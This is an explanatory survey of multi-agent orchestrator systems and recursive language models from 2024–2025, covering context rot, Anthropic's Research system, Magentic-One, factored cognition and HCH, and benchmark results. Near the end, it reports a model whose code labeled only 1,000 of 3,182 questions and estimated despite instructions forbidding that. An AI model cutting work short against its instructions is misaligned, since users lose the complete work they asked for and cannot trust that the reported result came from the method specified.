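# Orchestrator-and-subagent systems and recursive processing of long inputs, 2024–2025

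## Splitting a task among model calls

A language model answers one request at a time and can read only a limited amount of text for each. To get past these limits, developers write programs that make many requests, or calls, and combine the answers. In 2024 and 2025 they built two main kinds. In an orchestrator-and-subagent system, one model splits a task into parts and hands each part to another model. In a recursive system, a model splits a long input and calls models, sometimes copies of itself, on the pieces. Both kinds depend on decomposition, which is dividing a task into subtasks whose answers combine into an answer to the whole, and aggregation, which is combining those answers. The base model is the language model used for each call, not including any program around it.

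### What one call can hold

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at one call, including the instructions, the documents and the conversation so far. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gives the window of OpenAI's GPT-5 as 272,000 tokens, which is enough for a long novel but not for a company's archive.

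A model's accuracy can fall as its input grows, even when the input fits in the context window, an effect called context rot. *Context Rot*, a July 2025 technical report from Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, tested models on 306 questions about the chat history of a user and an assistant. The models received each question both with the full history (about 113,000 tokens on average, most of it irrelevant) and with only the relevant passages (about 300 tokens). Every model did much better with the passages alone. Given the full history and asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did.

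The comparison tests retrieval as well as reasoning, because the long form also requires the model to find the relevant passages before it can reason about them. Some of the gap for the Claude models came from their declining to answer when the history was ambiguous. Another of Chroma's tests isolates the effect of length better. The researchers hid one sentence in essays or research papers, asked a question that the sentence answers, and varied only the amount of surrounding text. Accuracy still fell with length, and it fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less alike in meaning. Adding a single decoy, such as a sentence about a professor's writing advice when the question was about a classmate's, lowered accuracy further. The position of the hidden sentence made no notable difference. Chroma does not claim to know the mechanism. Oddly, models did better when the researchers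 shuffled the surrounding sentences into random order than when the text read as coherent essays.

Context length quickly becomes a problem for agents, which Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The loop runs until the model judges its task done. On each turn, the model writes a request, such as a web search, and the surrounding program runs it and appends the results to the context. The model then reads the lengthened context and writes its next request. After enough turns, old search results fill the window.

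When the context no longer fits in the window, the crudest method is to cut off the excess. Anthropic's research system truncates any context beyond 200,000 tokens, so the agent saves its plan outside the window. Compaction loses less, because the program replaces earlier context with a summary and the agent continues from there. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this presumes that the agent can safely lose some of the early details. An agent that counts complaints in customer messages can keep a running total in its summary and drop the messages. But an agent that has to find which pairs of customers complained about the same fault may need a dropped message to match with a later one.

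### Splitting the task and splitting the input

Suppose someone wants the names of all the board members of 70 companies. A single agent would look up one company after another, and its context would fill with the web pages of all 70. An orchestrator, which is an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results, might instead give ten companies to each of seven subagents, which are agents with their own context windows. The subagents work at the same time, and each reads the pages for its ten companies and returns ten short lists. The orchestrator then joins the lists without reading the web pages.

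Anthropic reports that its Research system, which splits tasks in this way, found the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while a single agent searching sequentially did not. Telling what the splitting contributed requires a single-agent baseline, which is the score of one agent doing the whole task alone.

Now suppose a firm has 10,000 customer messages and wants to know how many are complaints. All the material is available from the start, but at 100 tokens a message it comes to a million tokens, nearly four times the context window of GPT-5. A program can split the messages into 100 batches of 100 and make one sub-call (a model call from inside another model's run) for each batch. Each sub-call reads about 10,000 tokens and returns a count of complaints, and ordinary code adds up the counts. If the model misclassifies two messages in every hundred, the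 total will be off by at most 200, and by less if some missed complaints are offset by harmless messages counted as complaints. In a recursive language model (RLM), the design that Zhang and colleagues propose, the system stores the input as a variable in a programming session, and the top-level model, called the root model, writes the code that makes the sub-calls.

This kind of counting is hard for a single call even when the input fits in the model's context window. The OOLONG benchmark has tasks in which the model must label nearly every entry in the input and then combine the labels, much like the complaints task. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 entire inputs of 131,000 tokens, about half its window, in one call, and it scored 44 out of 100.

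The two kinds of system overlap, since an orchestrator may give each subagent a share of the documents, and a root model may ask several different questions about the same passage. They typically pose different design problems, though. An orchestrator has to word each instruction so that a subagent with no other knowledge of the task can follow it. A recursive system divides the text and can use the same instruction for every piece, but a cut may separate two sentences that make sense only together.

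### Factored cognition and HCH

The idea behind such systems, factored cognition, predates them. It is the hypothesis that many small, separate pieces of work, each done with little context, can add up to hard thinking. *Factored Cognition*, an introduction by Ought, a research organization that spent several years on the idea, explains it with a thought experiment. A worker has 15 minutes for a task and can call on 100 assistants. The assistants are as capable and motivated as the worker and also have 15 minutes each, but they run so much faster that their answers come back at once. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, the tree holds 10,101 workers and about 2,500 hours of work, more than a full working year, though nobody in it thinks for longer than 15 minutes. Ought asks which tasks, if any, would stay out of reach.

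Some simpler arrangements cannot solve certain tasks. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* begins with a worker H who receives a problem x and returns an answer, H(x). This solves only what H can solve in 15 minutes. The next arrangement calls the worker several times in a row. Each worker receives the problem, the number of calls that remain and any partial answer from the worker before. Three calls triple the total time, but every worker has to spend some of the 15 minutes reading. If the problem takes 20 minutes just to understand, adding workers will not help unless one of them finds a smaller piece to pass on. Compaction has a similar limit, because an agent that resumes from a summary, like the second worker, knows only what the summary contains about the earlier work.

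A tree avoids the queue by letting a worker ask several sub-questions at once. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend), described an idealized version in 2016 under the name HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question just as Hugh would if he had the machine to consult. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on without end. Each node in the resulting tree is a person who has one question and little other context, can put sub-questions to further nodes, and has to rely on their answers. In a stronger variant, the nodes can also send each other messages and write to a shared memory.

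Christiano wanted HCH as a precise way to specify a person's considered judgment, and he intended to use it for training. Some tasks are too complicated for a person to check the result directly. For such tasks, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. It builds up a training signal for difficult problems by combining solutions to easier subproblems. Most developers of subagents and recursive calls in 2024 and 2025 had the more mundane goals of getting better answers and handling longer inputs. But their systems raise the same question as HCH, which is how much one node must be able to do for the tree to solve a hard problem.

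The customer messages require little of each node, which only has to recognize a complaint. For a hard proof, the top node has to find a useful way to divide the problem, which may be most of the difficulty. If it cannot, adding more nodes does not help. It also has to judge the answers it gets back. If it cannot tell a bad answer from a good one, a mistake far down the tree can reach the top. Christiano observed that if a prediction algorithm replaces the human, the system can be no more capable than that algorithm, and he did not know whether the system would even match it.

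### History: people as the nodes, then models

In the first tests, from September to November 2018, Ought had programmers work in relay, each spending ten minutes on a problem before passing code and notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. They solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. Ought then ran an experiment on checking answers instead of producing them (Ought, 2020). A year later, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI used a model instead of people to summarize sections of a book and then summarize the summaries. Zhang and colleagues classify this as a task-specific method for long inputs.

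Of the three experiments, the checking experiment shows the most about what a node with little context can do. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Judges who never saw the review each saw one step of the argument at a time and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim counted as true only if the judges passed every step.

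Across 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments, this procedure caught some of the false claims. Judges who saw only the bare claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, accuracy reached 0.69. Ten of the eleven claims that passed were true, but 14 of the 24 true claims failed. Even this modest result depends on hindsight, because Ought fitted both the method of pooling the judges' estimates and the pass mark to the data afterwards. The same fitting gave an accuracy of 0.55 for bare claims, and two other settings for the full arguments gave 0.59 and 0.55. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so small changes in the pooling changed the verdicts.

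The judges made some of their mistakes when the evidence was hard to fit into a short quotation. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations supporting it mentioned rich "kids" and "brats". A reader of the whole review would gather that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered through the text. True claims could also be hard to support with a quotation, because a reviewer can spend a paragraph making a film sound good without saying so in any one sentence.

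Under one setting, nine false claims got through. Ought attributed eight of them partly to steps that were still too complex to judge in isolation, and proposed smaller steps and larger trees, which it had not yet tried. The judges also had an easier job than a node in HCH would, because experts who had read the entire review did all the splitting. The experiment therefore did not test whether someone with little context can decide how to divide a problem.

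### The base models of 2024 and 2025

The nodes in the systems of 2024 and 2025 are language models, which improved while developers were experimenting with them. According to Chroma, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had a context window of one million tokens in early 2024, and Meta's Llama 4 had one of ten million in 2025. But window size is a poor guide to ability. GPT-5, a frontier model of August 2025, took in only 272,000 tokens. A comparison that Anthropic published in June 2025 is better evidence of ability. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4 gave a larger improvement on web research than doubling the number of tokens Sonnet 3.7 could use.

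Base models have improved a lot since the end of 2025. A way of splitting a task that failed in 2024 may have failed because the model could not write a clear instruction for a subagent, and the same split might work with a later model.

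## How an orchestrator divides work among subagents

In June 2025 Anthropic described its Research system in enough detail to follow a run from start to finish. It also published the system's prompts, the standing instructions each model receives before a question. ArthurChiao's *Anthropic 是如何构建 Multi-Agent Research 系统的* (2025), a Chinese translation of Anthropic's account, reprints the prompts in English.

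### One run of Anthropic's Research system

Suppose a user asks for a comparison of the tax systems of the countries in the European Union, an example from Anthropic's prompts. The orchestrator first reasons in writing about which tools fit the question, how complex it is, how many subagents it needs and what each should do. It also sorts the question into one of three types. The tax comparison is breadth-first, because it breaks into parts that subagents can research separately. "What really caused the 2008 financial crisis?" is depth-first, because subagents can examine its single subject from several angles. A question about the current population of Tokyo is straightforward, and one subagent can answer it. The orchestrator then saves its plan to memory, outside the context window.

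The orchestrator first sends one subagent to fetch a list of the current member states, because the rest of the plan depends on it. It then decides which features of a tax system to compare and starts four more subagents at the same time, for the key countries of northern, western, eastern and southern Europe. Anthropic reports that the orchestrator typically starts three to five subagents at once. Anthropic's early agents searched one step at a time. Running subagents in parallel, and letting each make several tool calls at once, cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

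Each subagent needs a task description with four parts: an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear boundaries. In the prompts that ArthurChiao reprints, Anthropic gives the orchestrator an example description to imitate, about the state of the semiconductor supply crisis as of 2025. The subagent should start with the quarterly reports of chip manufacturers such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, then move on to industry analysts and government programs, and prefer original sources to news aggregators. It should return a dense report of facts with dates and figures. The example is weakest on boundaries, because it specifies a topic and a year but leaves out what the other subagents are covering. In the tax comparison, if nobody has settled whether Austria counts as western or eastern Europe, two subagents may research it, or none may.

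The subagent first sets itself a budget of tool calls, from under five for a simple lookup to 15 for a very difficult task. It begins with short, broad queries, because agents by default tended to write long, specific ones that returned few results. It opens the promising pages in full, and after each result it considers how reliable the page is and what information is still missing. A subagent that exceeds 20 tool calls or about 100 sources is shut down.

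The subagent returns a condensed report to the orchestrator, which cannot easily tell if something was left out. Subagents must, however, report any contradictions they could not resolve. Anthropic likens the loss of information through retelling to a "game of telephone", and recommends that subagents save long outputs, such as code, to files and give the orchestrator only a reference to them.

When every subagent in the batch has finished, the orchestrator combines the findings and decides whether they are enough. If not, it can revise the plan and start more subagents. Anthropic tells it to stop once further research brings diminishing returns. The orchestrator must write the final report itself, without citations. A separate citation agent then receives the report and the sources and inserts the citations, but may not change the wording or spacing. The system compares the text, minus the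 citations, with the original and rejects it if they differ. This check covers only the text, so it would not catch a citation to the wrong page. The other handovers in the run have no such mechanical check.

### Magentic-One and its ledgers

Seven months earlier, Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft had published *Magentic-One*, a system whose orchestrator keeps much closer control. It divides the work by tool instead of by topic. The WebSurfer agent operates a browser, FileSurfer reads documents, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal, which involves no language model, runs them. To answer a test question about which two cities where US presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east, the orchestrator might have WebSurfer look up the birthplaces and their coordinates, and then have Coder write a program to compare them.

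The orchestrator keeps two written records, called ledgers. The task ledger lists known facts, facts to look up, facts to derive by calculation or reasoning, and educated guesses. The orchestrator bases its plan on these lists. Listing guesses separately lets the system use information from the model's training without treating it as established. If time runs out, the orchestrator can still answer with its best guess.

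Before every step, the orchestrator answers five questions in the progress ledger: whether the request is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction that agent should receive. Whenever the orchestrator detects a loop or a lack of progress, it adds one to a counter. Once the counter passes two, the orchestrator writes down what may have gone wrong and what it has learned, updates the task ledger and makes a new plan. All the agents then clear their contexts and start over.

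In Magentic-One, only one agent acts at a time, and WebSurfer carries out a single action per instruction, such as clicking a link, so the orchestrator can correct course after every step. Anthropic's orchestrator gives up this control so that it can run several searches at once. Magentic-One's close supervision was slow and expensive. Most problems took dozens of model calls, and Fourney and colleagues estimated that each task might take tens of minutes and cost several dollars.

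Magentic-One's benchmark scores are dated because they come from 2024 base models. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview together, it correctly answered 38.0% of the test questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants on which people score 92%. It scored 27.7% on AssistantBench, which consists of time-consuming questions about real websites. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, it completed 32.8% of the tasks with GPT-4o alone, compared with 78.2% for people. Its GAIA and AssistantBench scores were not significantly different from those of the best systems at the time, but two systems did better on WebArena.

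Fourney and colleagues also tested what the ledgers contribute by replacing the orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose which agent should act next. Performance on GAIA's validation questions fell by 31%. The simpler orchestrator had no ledgers, but it also made no plan, detected no loops and gave the agents no explicit instructions, so it is unclear which omission mattered most. Removing any one of the worker agents lowered performance by 21% to 39%, which is unsurprising because the system lost a tool each time.

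Fourney and colleagues did not compare their system with a single agent that had all the same tools. They believe the multi-agent design is one of the main reasons for the system's performance, but they call measuring its advantage over a single agent a key question for future research. They also suspect that coordination adds a fixed overhead, so it helps on long tasks and hurts on short ones. Their results on this are mixed. On AssistantBench, the version with o1-preview beat the best comparable system on medium and hard questions and lost on easy ones, but on GAIA it was ahead only on the easiest level.

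### Vague instructions and runaway effort

Some of Anthropic's early agents started 50 subagents for a simple query. Others searched endlessly for sources that did not exist or distracted each other with too many updates.

The semiconductor example in the prompts comes from a time when Anthropic still let the orchestrator write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Both readings of the instruction are reasonable, but a subagent cannot see which one the others have chosen. A single agent with the same vague instruction might also have picked the wrong year, but it would have had less reason to repeat its earlier searches because they would have been in its context.

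In the June 2025 system, the orchestrator also cannot steer the subagents while they run. It waits for the whole batch to finish, so one slow search can hold up everything. The subagents cannot coordinate with one another either. If one of the tax subagents finds after its first search that a planned comparison makes no sense, the other three carry on with it. Anthropic expected that letting agents work asynchronously would eventually be worthwhile, although it would make results harder to combine and errors harder to contain.

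Better task descriptions address the duplicated searches. Against the excess subagents, Anthropic wrote rules about effort into the prompts. Its account gives simple fact-finding one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison 2 to 4 subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research more than 10 subagents. The prompts that ArthurChiao reprints have a slightly different scale:

| Complexity of the question | Subagents | Example |
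|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | The tax deadline this year |
| Standard | 2–3 | A comparison of the top three cloud providers |
| Medium | 3–5 | The impact of AI on healthcare |
| High | 5–10, at most 20 | The birthplaces and ages of the chief executives of the Fortune 500 |

Anthropic says that agents struggle to judge how much effort a task needs, and that too much effort on simple queries was a common failure. A competent human research manager would know without being told that looking up a tax deadline takes one person. The orchestrator could find parts to hand out, but it judged poorly whether handing them out was worthwhile. With the rules, the people who wrote the prompt make most of that judgment in advance. The orchestrator still has to decide which row of the table a question belongs in, and if it picks the wrong row, it will follow the wrong rule.

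The rules are also rough. In one place Anthropic tells subagents to use fewer than five tool calls for a simple task, and in another to make at least five. For the Fortune 500 question, it suggests ten subagents with 50 executives each. A subagent may make at most 20 tool calls, so it cannot look up its executives one by one and must rely on finding pages that cover many of them.

It is hard to tell how serious the weakness was, because Anthropic does not report how often the orchestrator used more resources than a task needed, or whether later models still need the rules. Anthropic found that Claude 4 models, when given a prompt and a description of a failure, could diagnose the cause and suggest a better prompt. The orchestrator may therefore have lacked information as much as judgment, since it has to predict at the start of a run how the search will go, while a model diagnosing a failure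 is told what went wrong.

Magentic-One had related trouble with effort, although its orchestrator checked for loops at every step. Fourney and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the problems in its logs. The most common was persisting with actions that did not work, such as repeating a failed web search with the same query, and the second most common was accepting a result without checking it. The ranking is approximate because it relies on a model's labels.

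### The 90.2% gain and the extra tokens

Anthropic's main evidence for its design comes from an internal evaluation on research tasks. A system with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Since Sonnet 4 was the smaller model, the gain did not come from a stronger base model.

The figure is relative, so a rise from 10 points to 19 or from 50 to 95 would produce it. If the scale ran from 0 to 100, the single agent cannot have scored more than 53. Anthropic does not give the scores, the number of questions or how many tokens either system used. It says that multi-agent systems do especially well on breadth-first questions, such as the one about the board members of technology companies. An evaluation with many such questions would favor the multi-agent system, but Anthropic does not say what share of the questions were breadth-first.

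Relative gains also depend heavily on the measure. *WideSeek-R1* (2026) describes WideSearch as a benchmark of 200 questions that each call for a table of facts about many entities. *InfoSeeker* (2026) lists WideSearch results for one model, K2, working alone and in a multi-agent system. K2 got 1.1% of tables entirely right alone and 3.0% in the multi-agent system, a relative gain of 173%. Its score for individual table entries rose from 54.4 to 61.2, a relative gain of 12.5%.

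Anthropic explains its own gain by saying that multi-agent systems "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens". It bases this on BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find and easy to check. According to Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025), in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, the writer of each question picked a person, place or thing and a set of properties that only it has. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s TV series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, an immigrant from the Caribbean, and an actor whose father spent more than three decades in law enforcement. The writers made sure that another person could not find the answer within ten minutes.

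Persistence helps on questions like these, because an agent can check one candidate after another until one fits all the properties. Allabadi and colleagues cite OpenAI's own figures, in which its research agent scored about 10% with little computation and 51.5% with a great deal. The benchmark also requires a short, exact answer. When Allabadi and colleagues tried Anthropic's research product on 60 of the questions, it got none right, and they noticed that it often wrote long reports instead of short answers.

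They also built their own research agent, which breaks a question into sub-questions and searches for them one after another. It answered five of 20 sample questions correctly, but only one when they switched off the splitting. This is weak evidence for decomposition, because a difference of four questions could be chance, and without the splitting the agent also searched less, using only a single query.

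In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, three factors explained 95% of the variance in performance. Token use alone explained 80%, and the other two factors were the number of tool calls and the choice of model. These are correlations, and Anthropic does not describe which runs it compared. The factors also overlap, because every tool call adds its results to the context and so increases the token count.

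In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many as the single agent. These are averages, and the ratio in the internal evaluation may have been different. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* (January 2026) gives a ratio of 3 to 10 for equivalent tasks. Some of the extra tokens are overhead, since several agents need the same background and have to exchange messages and summaries. Multi-agent systems also often take longer than a single agent, despite working in parallel, and Anthropic now describes their main benefit as thoroughness instead of speed.

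So the 90.2% may reflect the division of labor, the extra tokens or both. Perhaps any way of using four times the tokens would have done as well, such as letting a single agent search for longer, or having several agents each try the whole task and using a final call to choose the best answer. If so, the orchestrator's splitting of the task added little.

But context rot or a full context window might also have kept a single agent from making good use of the extra tokens. In that case, separate context windows would make the extra tokens worth using. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* takes a similar view, that multi-agent systems perform better by "usefully consuming more tokens", and notes that some customers may prefer a cheaper, worse answer. Anthropic suggests that separate contexts also make subagents less dependent on what the first search found.

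The single agent may have failed on the board-member question because its context filled up, which splitting the task would fix. It may instead have given up too early, in which case an instruction to continue might have been enough.

The fact that token use predicts the score does not separate the effect of using more agents from the effect of using more tokens, because the two probably rose together in Anthropic's comparison. Separating them would require giving a single agent the multi-agent system's token budget, or holding a multi-agent system to the single agent's budget, and Anthropic reports neither test. Later researchers ran such comparisons, and *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that with equal budgets of thinking tokens, a single agent generally did at least as well on questions that require linking several facts.

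The prompts may also account for some of the gain. In its January 2026 article, Anthropic says it has seen teams spend months on elaborate multi-agent systems, only to find that a single agent with better prompts worked as well. Anthropic's engineers worked hard on the prompts for the Research system, but the company does not say how much work went into the prompts for the single agent that the system beat.

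## How a recursive language model reads an input longer than its context window

Everything an orchestrator works with, including its subagents' reports, has to fit in its context window. Zhang and colleagues designed the recursive language model for inputs that do not fit. They published their paper in December 2025, and a revised version in 2026 added comparisons with coding agents.

### The loop

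The program that runs a recursive language model (RLM) first opens a Python session and stores the whole prompt in a variable. It adds a function that sends text to a language model and returns the reply. The root model then receives a short description of the session, including the prompt's length, a short excerpt from its beginning, and instructions for accessing the rest. In the experiments, the root model also receives the question.

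The run then repeats a loop in which the root model writes code, the session executes it, and the program adds the code and a shortened version of its printed output to the root model's context. Variables keep their values between turns, so later code can use earlier results. The loop ends when the code stores a value in a variable called Final, which the program returns as the answer.

For the firm with 10,000 customer messages, the root model might print the first few lines to see the format and then write this:

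```python
messages = prompt.split("\n")
counts = []
for i in range(0, len(messages), 100):
    batch = "\n".join(messages[i:i + 100])
    reply = llm_query("Reply with the number of complaints:\n" + batch)
    counts.append(int(reply))
Final = sum(counts)
```

These lines make 100 sub-calls. The root model never reads the messages, apart from the few it printed.

The program shortens printed output so that a single command cannot fill the root model's context window. If each turn adds c tokens and the window holds K, the root model has at most K/c turns. According to the RLM prompt in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), the session cuts printed output at about 20,000 characters, or some 5,000 tokens. At that length per turn, GPT-5's window would hold about 50 turns. But each turn can start any number of sub-calls, so the limit on turns does not limit how much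 text the system can read.

In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, the root model ends a run by marking its final answer in its reply, either by writing it out or by naming a variable that contains it. A root model sometimes submitted its plan as the answer. In runs that the researchers collected from Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, the model misused the written-out form in 16% of turns and the variable form in 13%. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, the root model instead sets a flag in the session when the answer is ready, and its prompt includes a warning not to set the flag on the first turn, before looking at the input.

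### How an RLM differs from an agent that can call a model

Many agents can already run code, search files and call another model. Zhang and colleagues identify three ways their algorithm differs from such an agent, each of which removes a limit.

The root model of a recursive language model (RLM) gets the name of a variable that holds the user's prompt, not the prompt's full text. It can write `prompt[5000000:5010000]` to select 10,000 characters from the middle of a huge text, and the expression takes only a few tokens. By contrast, when an agent's context contains the entire prompt, the window limits the prompt's length, and the program has to compact the context when it fills up.

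The agent also has to write its answer token by token, so the answer cannot exceed the model's output limit. An RLM can instead return a variable that code has filled piece by piece. In one run, the code joined 10,731 pairs of user IDs into an answer of about 160,000 characters.

The third difference, which Zhang and colleagues consider perhaps the most important, is that the agent runs code and calls a model as separate actions, so it has to write every request itself. To count the complaints, it would have to write 100 requests and copy 100 messages into each, about a million tokens in total. In an RLM, the model call is a function inside the session, so the same few lines of code can make 100 calls or 100,000. Anthropic's orchestrator has the same limitation as the agent because it writes a separate description for each subagent, which is practical for five subagents but not for thousands.

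### Tasks whose work grows at different rates

Zhang and colleagues argue that the length of text a model can handle depends on the task, so they chose tests based on how fast the work each one requires grows with the length of the input.

In S-NIAH (single needle in a haystack), the model has to find one phrase or number in a large amount of unrelated text. There is still only one item to find when the text is longer, and GPT-5 does well even on long inputs.

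BrowseComp-Plus and CodeQA also need a roughly constant amount of evidence, although finding it takes more reasoning. BrowseComp-Plus is a version of BrowseComp that uses a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web. Zhang and colleagues used 150 of its questions and supplied 1,000 documents with each. Each set of documents totaled 6 to 11 million tokens, or 22 to 40 times GPT-5's context window. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about code repositories of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens, and each question depends on a fixed number of files.

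The work in OOLONG grows in proportion to the input because the model has to label every entry. In *Oolong*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark's synthetic part from collections of short texts that people had already sorted into categories. Zhang and colleagues used one of these collections, in which every entry is a general-knowledge question with a date and a user ID. The answer to each question belongs to one of six categories, such as a number, a place or a person, but the input does not give the category. One task is to decide whether abstract concepts are more common than numbers among the answers to 3,182 questions.

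Labeling a single entry is easy, because Bertsch and colleagues removed the entries that two moderately capable models both got wrong. But the scoring is strict when the answer is a count. An answer of ŷ scores 0.75^|y − ŷ| when the correct count is y, so a count off by one scores 0.75 and a count off by ten scores less than 0.06.

In OOLONG-Pairs, which Zhang and colleagues made from the same data, the model must list every pair of users that meets some condition. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of entries.

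### Half a million pairs from 1,000 labels

A list of 1,000 entries has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and a model would have to generate an enormous amount of text to reason about each one. Sub-calls only have to label the entries, which takes ten calls in batches of 100. Ordinary code can then compare all the pairs in a fraction of a second.

Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which Qwen3-Coder did this. The input had 787 questions, and the task was to list all pairs of users who had each asked at least one question about an abstract concept or an abbreviation. The root model printed a few lines to learn the format and had sub-calls label the questions in batches of 100. Its code then grouped the labels by user, found 131 users who met the condition, and formed all 8,515 possible pairs.

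So the part of the task that grows quadratically needed no language model. The same is true of all 20 OOLONG-Pairs queries, because each sets a condition for each user in a pair, and code can check both conditions once it has the labels. If the firm wanted to know which pairs of customers had complained about the same fault, a model, not code, would have to compare the messages themselves. If each sub-call read two batches of 100 messages, covering every pair would take 45 calls for 1,000 messages and 4,950 for 10,000. An RLM can also write a loop that makes those calls, but OOLONG-Pairs does not test this.

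Pairing also magnifies labeling errors. If the sub-calls had missed 13 of the 131 users, about 10%, the list would have lost 19% of the pairs.

The run still failed because of a problem in returning the answer, not because of the labels. The root model had the list in a variable after its first step and tried to return it, but the program did not accept the attempt. The root model then checked its work, repeated the labeling with new sub-calls, and did so five more times. When the program finally prompted it for an answer, the root model wrote out a different list instead of using the stored one, and that list was wrong.

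A model can also reach a correct answer by a poor method. In the OOLONG task with 3,182 questions, Qwen3-Coder's code stopped after labeling 1,000 of them, although the instructions prohibited estimating. The model still answered correctly that abstract concepts were less common than numbers. Labeling about a third of the questions may be enough for such a comparison, but not for an exact count.

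Bertsch and colleagues had foreseen that a system could solve their synthetic tasks this way, by labeling the entries one at a time and adding up the labels with code. They defended the test on the grounds that real users tend to hand over a whole file with a question and do not break up the task, but an RLM does this for them.

### Keeping the text outside the window

Recursion depth is how many levels of sub-calls the system allows below the root model. At depth 0, the root model has the session but cannot make sub-calls. At depth 1, it can make ordinary model calls, which have no session of their own. Zhang and colleagues compared both depths with other systems built on GPT-5, including CodeAct, an agent that runs code but has the prompt in its context window, and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. OOLONG-Pairs scores are F1, which falls when the list omits correct pairs or includes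 wrong ones. Dollar amounts are average costs per task, where available.

| System, with GPT-5 | Location of the text | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one call | In the window | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| CodeAct | In the window | 22.0 ($0.06) | 51.0 ($0.71) | 38.0 ($0.61) | 24.7 ($0.75) |
| CodeAct with sub-calls | In the window | 24.0 ($0.06) | 0.0 | 40.0 ($0.85) | 28.4 ($1.11) |
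| OpenCode | In the window | 18.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| OpenCode | In a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 0 | In a variable | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| RLM, depth 1 | In a variable | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

The two rows for OpenCode show the effect of the text's location most clearly, because nothing else differs between them. Moving the text to a file raised OpenCode's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 0.0 to 94.0, above the RLM's score at either depth. The score for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 0.0 to 84.0 with Claude Opus 4.1. The first version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues did not include these agents. The best alternative it tested on this benchmark was a compaction agent, which scored 70.5, so the RLM's advantage seemed larger than it is.

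The scores of zero are weak evidence of the models' ability, because an input of 6 million tokens does not fit in the context window. CodeAct avoided a zero only because it had a search tool for this test.

One run on BrowseComp-Plus shows how little of the text a system may have to read. The question described a town festival named after a vegetable and fish stew and asked who had won its beauty pageant in a certain year. GPT-5 searched 1,000 documents, totaling 8.3 million tokens, for words from the question, such as "festival", and for guesses, such as "dinengdeng", a Filipino stew, and "La Union", a province of the Philippines. A sub-call read one promising article and returned the winner's name, and two further sub-calls confirmed it. The run cost 8 cents, while Zhang and colleagues estimate that having even the cheaper GPT-5-mini read 6 to 11 million tokens would cost between $1.50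 and $2.75. GPT-5 found the answer mainly through keyword search, which benefited from its knowledge of Filipino food.

Keeping the text outside the context window helps less reliably when the text would fit inside it. On OOLONG, whose inputs fill only about half of GPT-5's window, putting the input in a file raised OpenCode's score with GPT-5 from 32.0 to 52.0 but lowered its score with Qwen3-Coder from 36.0 to 24.0. The RLM at depth 0 scored 36.0, below the 44.0 that GPT-5 scored by reading the text directly.

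Bertsch and colleagues found a similar loss on the realistic part of OOLONG, which asks about transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. They gave GPT-5 a search tool and the ability to run code instead of the transcript. It scored 16 points lower than when it read one transcript directly, and 18 points lower with two transcripts. Players may discuss the same spell for many turns or return to it much later, so a keyword search finds only fragments of the discussion.

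### What sub-calls add

At depth 0, the root model cannot call another model to label the OOLONG entries. It could print the entries and read them in portions, but Zhang and colleagues observed that it used keyword rules instead. These rules get some labels right. For example, a question that contains "stand for" is probably about an abbreviation. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes the same constraint for agents whose window is too small for the whole input, which have to rely on text patterns or selected passages, whereas subagents can read all of it in chunks.

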